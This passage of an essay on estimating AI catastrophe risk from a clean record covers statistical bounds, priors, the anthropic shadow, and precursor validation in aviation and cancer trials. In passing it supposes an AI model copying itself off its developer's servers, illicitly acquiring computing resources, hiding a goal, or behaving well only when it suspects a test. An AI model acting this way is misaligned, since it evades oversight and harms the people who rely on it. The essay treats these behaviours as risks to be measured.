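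*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding such bounds together makes them looser. Ten years without a catastrophe of any kind give a bound of 26 per cent on the total yearly risk. If an analyst splits that risk into three routes, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a loss of control, each route gets its own bound of 26 per cent, and the combined bound rises to 59 per cent even though the evidence is the same.

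Counting something more plentiful than years does not lower the bound for next year either. If people have a billion conversations with chatbots every year, four years without a catastrophe amount to four billion trials without one, and the bound per conversation drops below one in a billion. But next year will bring another billion conversations, so the bound for the whole year is again 53 per cent. In general, if next year's exposure is $k$ times all the exposure so far, the bound for next year is $1 - 0.05^k$.

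Growth in use makes this bound much looser. If use doubles every year, the first four years contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of exposure, 15 in total, and the fifth year contributes 16. The bound for the fifth year is 96 per cent. As long as the doubling continues, each new year adds more exposure than all previous years combined, so the bound never falls below 95 per cent, however many years pass without a catastrophe.

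### Whether the years are alike

Developers replace their models every few months, and the new ones can do things that the old ones could not, so GPT-4o's record is probably weak evidence about its successors. The basic calculation does not account for this, because it treats 2023 and 2026 as two runs of the same experiment. If only the latest year is a fair guide to the next one, $n$ is 1 and the bound is 95 per cent.

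The years may not be independent either. Perhaps all four passed without a catastrophe because no model was yet capable of causing one. If so, they count as a single observation and provide no evidence about what happens once a model is capable. A model may already be capable of causing a catastrophe through cyberattacks, since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold.

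AI could also become safer over time. If developers learn to control their models faster than the models become dangerous, an estimate based on the early years will overstate the present risk. No one can tell from the absence of a catastrophe whether the risk is rising or falling.

### What a prior adds

Bayesian statisticians ask how a clean record should change what somebody already thought. They start from a *prior*, a distribution that describes the person's opinion about $p$ before seeing the record. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two settings, $a$ and $b$. It works roughly as if the person had already watched $a+b$ years go by and seen a catastrophe in $a$ of them. After $n$ clean years, the expected yearly risk is

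$$E[p] = \frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

| Prior | Before any data | After 4 clean years | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 50% | 17% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys ($a=0.5$, $b=0.5$) | 50% | 10% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Worried ($a=1$, $b=9$) | 10% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Fairly confident ($a=1$, $b=99$) | 1% | 0.96% | 0.91% | 0.5% |
| Very confident ($a=1$, $b=999$) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

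Four years without a catastrophe barely change the estimate of anyone who started with an opinion. They do change the estimates in the top two rows, but statisticians use both of those priors to represent having no opinion, and one gives 17 per cent while the other gives 10. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this kind of conflict and recommends priors that use what the analyst knows.

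It also argues that choosing a high figure to be on the safe side can backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, a government that ranked dangers by their 95 per cent bounds would tend to put the newest technology at the top only because it had the shortest record.

An informative prior is much harder to find for AI than for surgery, where other hospitals have done similar operations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI-caused extinction into four components and finds no historical precedents or close analogies for any of them. It instead uses rough guesses chosen to match the figures that experts already give, so its numbers can't be used to check those figures.

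### Two theories that both expect quiet years

In most fields the prior matters less and less as data come in. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this will not happen with AI. Take a "doomed" theory, on which AI eventually destroys humanity, and a "safe" theory, on which it does not. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between the two theories after some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence on one theory divided by its probability on the other.
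2. Both theories predict that the years before a catastrophe look normal. The likelihood ratio for another safe year is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay about where they were.
3. The starting odds depend on a person's framework. Somebody who thinks of AI as a powerful optimiser with the wrong goals finds doom simple to explain and survival complicated. For somebody who thinks about how institutions adapt, it is the other way round.
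4. Other kinds of evidence do not settle the matter, because the two people read them in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one of them sees capabilities outrunning control, and the other sees a warning that will spur governments to act.
5. A precise probability of doom therefore mostly reflects the framework its author started with.

Made-up numbers help test the second premise. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent on the safe theory, but starts at 0.1 per cent and triples every year on the doomed theory. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 99.6 per cent on the safe theory and 96.0 per cent on the doomed one, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. Somebody who began with even odds would then give the doomed theory 49 per cent. Three more years without a catastrophe would lower that to 15 per cent, but only after everyone had lived through years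 in which the risk, on the doomed theory, was 8, 24 and 73 per cent.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a "skeptic" group put it at 0.001. If each group's risk is spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100, both forecasts imply a probability above 98 per cent that the first four years pass without a catastrophe, so four such years are only weak evidence for the skeptic group's forecast. It would take about 780 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour that forecast by 20 to 1.

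The second premise describes most people's views and the record so far well, but it fails for any theory that predicts a catastrophe by a particular date. In October 2026 some AI company insiders reportedly expected a major event within six to twelve months. If an insider puts the chance of such an event within a year at 80 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent, a year without one would cut the odds of the insider's view against the sceptic's to about a fifth of what they were. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place is therefore too strong. A thousand years without a catastrophe would discredit any theory on which one was likely within a century. Only a theory that sets no time limit would survive, and such a theory gives no reason to expect a catastrophe soon.

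To illustrate its third premise, the essay cites Nick Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares it to an incoming asteroid. According to a footnote, Bostrom does not commit to a probability and works through the whole range from 1 to 99 per cent. The two may therefore disagree less about what will happen than about which risks are worth taking.

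The fourth premise is true of some evidence. People could read the PHP flaws of October 2026 either way, since AI found holes that criminals might have used and got them fixed. But if a model tried to copy itself out of its developer's servers during ordinary work, both sides would presumably become more worried.

The essay's own remedy relies on evidence of this kind. It suggests that people with rival theories agree in advance on an event that must precede doom, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on how each would react if it happened. Suppose the theory that predicts doom gives that event a 50 per cent chance each year and the theory that predicts safety gives it 5 per cent. Five years without the event would cut the odds on doom to about a twenty-fifth of their starting value.

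### Asteroids

Nobody has ever seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can give fairly precise odds of an impact because they track orbits and date old craters instead of counting the years without a catastrophe. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent, and within about a week further observations had lowered it to below 0.01 per cent. Each measurement of the asteroid's position fitted some orbits better than others, so people with very different priors would have reached nearly the same answer.

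The essay treats this as the opposite of the AI case. One critic replied with a thought experiment in which the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The critic argued that they would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they understand physics. The essay's author agreed, but answered that the inhabitants all accept the same physics, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

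The critic also observed that people on both sides of the AI debate appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, which others can check. This seems right. The essay assumes, without showing, that a theory predicting catastrophe and a theory predicting safety can fit all of today's evidence equally well. Any such theory also makes many smaller claims, such as whether training tends to produce models that deceive people, and some of those claims will turn out to be false. Still, AI has no equivalent of an orbit, a single quantity that everyone agrees would settle the question and that gets easier to measure every night.

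A calculation from a mechanism is also only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster $X$ is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument $A$ is sound. The full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

"Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, as its test case. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Arguments about AI are far less secure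 than particle physics, so a probability of doom derived from one of them deserves little trust if it is tiny or close to 100 per cent.

### The anthropic shadow

If the catastrophe is extinction, some philosophers think a clean record is even weaker evidence about its probability, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on historical frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that nobody could be alive to observe. The argument doesn't apply to a disaster at California's threshold, which would leave billions of witnesses.

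Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had worked out a simple version. Let $P$ be the chance that a supervolcano erupts in some past period, and $Q$ the chance that humans survive the eruption. Given that humans are here today, the probability that there was an eruption is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this is 1/11, or 9 per cent, so the true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high. As $Q$ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković concluded that the past is useless as a guide to disasters nobody could survive.

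Others have made the same point about nuclear war, one of the man-made dangers most similar to AI. According to a popular version, which Jessica Taylor criticises in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, humanity's survival of the Cold War is no evidence that nuclear war was unlikely, because anyone who can ask the question must live in a world that survived.

Thomas (2024) gives the most thorough reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagining two observers. Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions sometimes kill everyone. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where she is safe from them. Jill would have been around to notice if life on Earth had ended, so she can take the historical record at face value. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, so it would be odd if he had to reach a different conclusion just because he lives on Earth.

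The 5.5 is a correct answer to a different question. According to Thomas, two effects are at work. Among planets whose inhabitants survive, the record does contain fewer eruptions than one would expect from $P$. But survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and this exactly offsets the first effect. The algebra is short. The probability of seeing $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods and surviving all of them is

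$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k$$

The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on $P$, so it cancels when Jack compares values of $P$. The remaining formula is the one he would use to estimate the bias of a coin.

Toby Crisford makes much the same argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and adds a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either gun. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Yet somebody who thinks that survival carries no information should be happy to switch. One commenter defended that view and later withdrew it.

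Crisford finds that the shadow returns if the universe contains a great many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were picked at random from all observers who live at the same point in their own planet's history. He considers that choice of group arbitrary, and it is hard to see why anyone should make it when deciding how much to worry about AI.

Even where the anthropic shadow might matter, correcting for it may change little. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) sets an upper limit on the rate of cosmic events that would destroy the Earth, using the Earth's fairly late formation as evidence instead of its survival. If such events were common, most observers would find themselves on older planets, which formed before the destruction. At 95 per cent confidence, this method gives a limit of one event per 2.5 billion years. Thomas shows that applying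 the rule of three to the record of 13.7 billion years without such an event gives a limit of about one per 4.5 billion years.

Thomas and Crisford seem to have the stronger argument. The years since 2022 are evidence against a high risk of extinction, just as they are evidence against a high risk of anything else that has not happened. This evidence is weak because it covers only four years and the systems keep changing.

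### Evidence that does not need a catastrophe

Counting near misses is not enough to learn more about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose there are two AI near misses a year for five years, and none of the ten turns into a catastrophe. The rule behind the table of clean years puts the share of near misses that turn into catastrophes below 26 per cent. At two near misses a year, that allows a yearly risk of up to 45 per cent, the same bound that five clean years give without counting near misses.

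Knowing why each near miss stopped short helps in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If two independent safeguards still stood between each near miss and disaster, and engineers know that each fails one time in ten, then about 1 in 100 near misses should become a catastrophe. At about two near misses a year, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent. This estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a model capable of disabling one might also be able to disable the other.

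Testing a model directly has a similar limit. A developer that tries a billion inputs and sees no catastrophic behaviour can bound the rate at about three per billion. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound still allows about three catastrophes a day. The trials would also be a poor guide to the model's later behaviour if it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety theory, hopes to estimate the probability of such rare failures from a model's internal structure, without having to find one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an action that counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a separate feature inside the model causes each of these, and each feature is active 1 time in 100, the estimate is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. No amount of sampling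 could measure a probability that small. But if a single hidden goal activated all 20 features, the true rate could be 1 in 100. The Center acknowledges that its methods have not yet outperformed existing sampling techniques, and that they require a detector of catastrophic actions, which it does not know how to build.

Some experts doubt that one-off events have a calculable probability at all. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky noted that Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf, two pioneers of computing, could agree only that the risk of nuclear war was too high. Orlitsky considers such yes-or-no events impossible to predict. He contrasts them with problems that involve many possible rare events, for which he uses the Good–Turing formula. If $N_1$ of the $N$ events on record are the only ones of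 their kind, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about

$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Orlitsky and his students used this approach on more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in about 12,000 cities, and their predictions for cities with few or no attacks tracked the real numbers well. The same formula could be useful for AI incidents. If 50 of 1,000 recorded incidents were unlike any other, about 5 per cent of future ones should be new in kind. The formula could not predict how much harm a new kind of incident would do, which could range from embarrassing a company to killing a million people.

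Forecasters still estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In one study that Lohn cites, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.0038. Such an estimate can draw on tests, economics and history as well as the absence of a catastrophe, but the number alone doesn't show how much of it is based on evidence and how much is a guess.

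Lohn proposes splitting a probability estimate into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 25 per cent, because in each the second number is three times the first. An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know the odds already, so more research would be of little use to them, while an expert who gives the second is saying that almost everything remains to be found out.

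## How a precursor is validated when the outcome can be observed

Minor failures can warn of a catastrophe only if they become more common when a catastrophe becomes more likely. *Validation* of a precursor means recording both the precursor and the endpoint, then checking whether the first predicts the second. Aviation and medicine can do this because fatal plane crashes and deaths from disease still occur. In both fields, some precursors that experts had good reason to trust have failed this test.

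### Incidents and deaths on US airlines

An airline with many mishaps seems more likely to have a fatal crash, because luck often decides whether a mishap kills anyone. Mishaps are also common enough to give steadier statistics than fatal crashes. In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, compared major airlines by their accidents and incidents without noting which accidents had been fatal.

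Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Alexander Wang tested the idea in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each major US airline, they calculated the number of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures from January 1990 to March 1996. They also calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die, which is essentially what IATA calls fatality risk. They then calculated the *correlation* between the two, which is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises.

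| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more mishaps tended to have lower death rates. Leaving out the minor events made the indicator worse, as Barnett had already remarked in *World Aviation Safety Data* (1997), even though it should have helped.

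There were few major airlines, and a correlation based on few cases can easily arise by chance, so this one does not mean that mishaps protect passengers. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test.

The death rates were also mostly noise. The large, long-established US airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir accounted for more than half of their combined death risk, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11 per cent chance that the unluckiest of several equally safe airlines would do that badly. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. From 1997 to February 2000, USAir had no passenger deaths on domestic flights, while American Airlines, which had had none in 1987–1996, had a fatal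 accident.

No precursor can predict luck. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation in airlines' recorded death rates that reflects real differences in safety, the observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 10 per cent, even a perfect precursor would show a correlation of only about 0.32. Barnett and Wang's result is therefore weak evidence that mishap rates are useless, but better evidence that nobody had grounds for ranking airlines by them.

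Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, compared years instead of airlines, using US domestic flights from 1987 to 2006. The correlation with passenger death risk was −0.18 for accidents per departure, 0.41 for fatal accidents and 0.56 for hull losses. With twenty years of data, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and only the one for hull losses is.

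But hull losses are hardly an early warning. The same crash often destroys the aircraft and kills its passengers, so it raises both numbers. A test of an early warning would compare mishaps in one year with deaths in later years. Barnett's same-year comparison made sense because its purpose was to choose between safety statistics, not to find early warnings.

A non-fatal accident can be evidence that the system works. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it at an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba without killing anyone. Accident statistics count that landing as one accident, the same as a crash that kills everyone on board. Barnett notes that many people found the landing more reassuring than horrifying.

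### Why the link keeps changing

Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, give a more general reason why incidents can be a poor guide to accidents. Safety improves if there are fewer dangerous incidents, but also if each incident is less likely to end in an accident. In symbols,

$$A = I \times q$$

where $A$ is the accident rate, $I$ is the rate of dangerous incidents, and $q$ is the chance that an incident becomes an accident. Counting incidents measures only $I$, while much of the industry's work, such as fitting collision-avoidance systems, is meant to reduce $q$.

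According to Barnett and Wang, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. The risk of death per reported event therefore fell to a sixth. Anyone who had treated the reports as a warning would have expected a disaster while flying was becoming much safer.

Some of the doubling may reflect better reporting. Barnett's 2007 article attributes it to accidents alone, but Oster and Zorn's figures show accident rates falling over roughly the same period, so the increase was probably mostly in incidents. Incident counts depend heavily on who reports them. The FAA introduced a program, which controllers called the "snitch patch", that automatically recorded when aircraft under air traffic control came too close together. Reported controller errors then rose from 723 in 1983 to 1,888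 in 1984.

Oster and Zorn looked for precursors of midair collisions in these records. Controllers' errors in managing aircraft en route had a correlation of 0.20 with collisions over four years. The correlation was 0.44 for near collisions that pilots reported to the FAA, and 0.71 for the most dangerous of these, in which only chance prevented a collision. The last figure is not statistically significant, because it covers only five years and would have to exceed about 0.88.

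It was not even clear whether near collisions were becoming more common. Reports to the FAA rose from 589 in 1984 to 1,063 in 1987, while reports to NASA's separate voluntary scheme fell. Oster and Zorn still thought incident data could become useful if definitions and reporting habits stayed the same for long enough, though they expected the link between incidents and accidents to keep changing as safety improved.

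### Near misses as lessons

Near misses can also be valuable without predicting anything. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether US airlines became safer after near misses. They used data from 1990 to 2007, covering 64 airlines according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). Their fixed-effects Poisson regression compares each airline's record with its own record at other times, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as one flying in worse weather than another, don't distort the result.

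Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, but not after those that seemed harmless, such as a faulty cockpit display or a crew member falling ill. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, for airlines to learn from a near miss, it has to fit a recognised category, and people have to know that events in that category have caused accidents before.

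Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 is the researchers' example of a missed lesson. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft ran through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had worked before, so people had come to see them as normal.

This research is compatible with Barnett's correlations. If an airline fixes the problems that a near miss reveals, a later crash becomes less likely. Near misses can therefore be useful warnings even if few deaths follow them, especially at airlines that learn well from them. To validate a warning fairly, researchers also need to know how people responded to it.

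Barnett and Wang also want safety professionals to learn whatever they can from every non-fatal event, but they object to using counts of such events to measure how safe an airline is now.

### Suppressing a warning sign in heart patients

Medicine has an advantage over aviation because researchers can deliberately change a warning sign and see whether the outcome changes too. They often want to use the sign as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that replaces the true endpoint because it comes sooner or more often. A drug trial that waits for enough deaths can take many years, while one that measures heartbeats or tumours can finish much earlier.

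People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and they could reasonably hope that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. It did for 1,727, and the researchers randomly assigned those patients to continue on the drug or take a placebo.

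Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. In the preliminary results, 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final death totals as 63 of 755 and 26 of 743. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated over an average of ten months.

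The extra beats were a sign of danger, but a sign can predict death without causing it, and a drug that suppresses the beats can also affect the heart in other ways. The trial compared patients whose beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the failure cannot be explained by the drugs not working on the surrogate.

Researchers should also avoid overgeneralizing CAST's result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's use, argues that doctors have wrongly applied that result to many heart conditions that the trial did not study.

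### Prentice's criteria

In the same year as the CAST report, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the true endpoint. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test that finds no effect of treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out four criteria:

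| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$ | The treatment affects the true endpoint |
| $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$ | The treatment affects the surrogate |
| $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$ | The surrogate predicts the true endpoint |
| $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$ | Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no information about the true endpoint |

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. For example, a new cancer drug might make tumours disappear in 60 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent on the old treatment. Within five years, 10 per cent of the patients whose tumours disappear die, as do 30 per cent of the rest. The fourth criterion holds if those two death rates are the same under both treatments. The new drug then reduces deaths from 22 to 18 per cent, as we would expect from its effect on the surrogate, tumour disappearance.

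Suppose the new drug also damages the heart and adds 5 percentage points to both death rates. Patients whose tumours disappear still die much less often than the others, and the drug still makes more tumours disappear. But 23 per cent of its patients die, one percentage point more than on the old treatment. The surrogate meets the second and third criteria, yet a regulator relying on it would approve the worse drug.

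In CAST, the extra beats met the third criterion but not the fourth. If the beats had fully accounted for the drugs' effect on survival, suppressing them should have reduced deaths.

The criteria are hard to use in practice. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a multiple sclerosis study, describes the usual test for the fourth criterion, which is whether the treatment's effect on the true endpoint stops being statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A surrogate can pass this test because the trial was too small to detect the remaining effect. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment also may not meet them for another.

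Even a surrogate that meets the fourth criterion exactly can mislead about individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives a counterexample and explains that the criterion describes whole populations, in which benefit to some people can hide harm to others. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

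### Comparing many trials

Medical statisticians therefore also ask whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. One trial cannot answer this, because it provides only one pair of effects. Researchers need many randomised trials, each of which measured both. If trial $i$ found an effect $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the true endpoint, they fit a line through the results:

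$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the effect that the line does not explain. The *trial-level $R^2$* is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line does explain. A common guideline calls 0.7 or more strong, 0.5 to 0.69 moderate, and anything lower weak.

Predicting what will happen to a patient is very different from this, as breast cancer trials show. Many patients receive drugs before surgery, and a pathologist then checks whether any invasive cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removed. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials in which patients with no invasive cancer remaining had relapses and other serious events, including death, at 44 per cent of the rate of the others. A doctor could use that finding to reassure a patient, but the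 trial-level $R^2$ was only 0.03, so a regulator could not use the pathologist's results to tell which drug would keep more patients well.

Defenders of the surrogate objected that 12 trials were too few and that their treatments were too similar in effect. Conforti, Pala and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint*, collected 54 trials and still found only a weak link. They calculated that a new treatment would have to make tumours disappear 5.19 times as often as the old one before anyone could confidently predict longer survival without the disease. The largest ratio in any of their trials was 3.0.

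Conforti, Loibl and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, repeated the test with individual patient records from 11 trials and again found a weak link. But The ASCO Post's *Distant Disease–Free Survival as a Surrogate for Overall Survival in Trials* reports that another surrogate, the time patients live without the cancer spreading to distant parts of the body, predicts treatments' effects on survival very well, except for tumours that respond to hormones.

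| Surrogate | True endpoint | Trials | Patients | Trial-level $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour disappearance, breast cancer | Survival without relapse or other serious events | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 |
| Tumour disappearance, breast cancer | Overall survival | 54 | 32,611 | 0.08 |
| Tumour disappearance, breast cancer | Overall survival | 11 | 12,247 | 0.07 |
| Survival without distant spread, breast cancer | Overall survival | 11 | 12,247 | 0.91 |
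| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 |
| Survival without progression, bowel cancer, earlier analysis | Overall survival | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 |
| Survival without progression, bowel cancer, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 |

The two rows on bowel cancer show that a validated surrogate can stop predicting survival. When doctors had few treatments to offer after a tumour started growing again, delaying its growth reliably meant longer survival. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because better treatments for that stage became available. A surrogate validated on old treatments may also fail for a new drug that works in a different way.

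People still confuse predicting a patient's outcome with predicting a treatment's effect. *Pathological complete response as a surrogate to improved survival* (2022) found that patients with HER2-positive breast cancer whose tumours disappeared had about a quarter of the others' death rate, and concluded that tumour disappearance may be an appropriate endpoint for research. That does not follow, for three reasons that Buyse and colleagues set out:

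- The treatment may affect survival in some way that does not involve the tumour, for example by poisoning the patient.
- A milder cancer may be both easier to remove with drugs and less likely to kill, so the two outcomes go together whatever the treatment does.
- Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, which narrows the gap in survival between the drugs.

When doctors act on a warning and prevent the outcome, the warning becomes less predictive of that outcome. Something similar happens when airlines learn from near misses.

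The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts tumour disappearance as a basis for early approval of a breast cancer drug, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before it grants full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable. The compromise is workable because the data will eventually include the deaths and relapses that could show tumour disappearance to be a poor surrogate for long-term benefit.

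Barnett's tests are more like the comparison between patients than the comparison between trials. They check whether airlines or years with more mishaps have more deaths, not whether a safety measure that prevents mishaps also prevents deaths. To check that, researchers would need many safety measures with known effects on both mishaps and deaths, and fatal crashes are too rare to measure the effects on deaths.

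### The two-by-two table

For a simple warning that is either present or absent, validation starts with four counts:

| | Outcome happened | Outcome did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **No warning** | $c$ | $d$ |

*Sensitivity* is the share of outcomes that had a warning, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without the outcome that had a warning anyway:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{a}{a+c} \qquad\qquad \text{False-alarm rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}$$

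Each formula uses only one column, so sensitivity can be estimated only from crashes and the false-alarm rate only from uneventful flights. A useful warning must do well on both measures, since an alarm that rings constantly has a sensitivity of 100 per cent but also a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

For example, suppose we have records of 1,000 airline-years, each covering one airline for one year, and we count a high mishap rate in the previous year as a warning. A fatal crash happened in 20 of the airline-years, and 15 of those 20 had a warning. So did 196 of the 980 without a fatal crash. The sensitivity is 75 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent. Only 15 of the 211 warnings, or 7 per cent, came before a crash, but a crash was still about 11 times as likely after a warning as without one.

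The small number of crashes limits the precision of the sensitivity estimate. With 980 uneventful years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 18 to 23 per cent. With 20 crashes, the interval for the sensitivity runs from about 53 to 89 per cent. If there had been only four crashes (the number of fatal accidents ICAO counted in 2025) and three had followed a warning, the sensitivity would still be 75 per cent, but the interval would run from 30 to 95 per cent.

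A good table does not prove that removing the warning sign would prevent the outcome. Before CAST, extra heartbeats would have predicted death reasonably well in such a table, because patients who had them were more likely to die.

When no outcomes have occurred, half of the table comparing precursors with outcomes is empty. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four US airports in which no taxiing aircraft collided, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

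| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

Georgetown's account puts Atlanta's rate of close calls 31 per cent above Minneapolis's, but its own counts put it 11 per cent below. Memphis had by far the highest rate. If a warning means more than 20 close calls per 100,000 interactions, only Memphis of the four airports gets one. The false-alarm rate for that month is one in four. The sensitivity is undefined (zero divided by zero) because there were no accidents to detect, so the data cannot show whether Memphis was more dangerous than the other airports or just better at moving aircraft safely through a tight space.

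## Testing AI precursors without an observed catastrophe

AI safety researchers have the same problem as anyone studying those four airports, but they can't fix it by collecting more data elsewhere, because the accident they worry about has never happened anywhere. The problem can be put as a short argument:

1. To validate a precursor, researchers need cases in which the endpoint happened as well as cases in which it did not.
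2. Outside war, no known event has met any of the numerical definitions of an AI catastrophe.
3. Therefore nobody has validated any AI precursor against an AI catastrophe.

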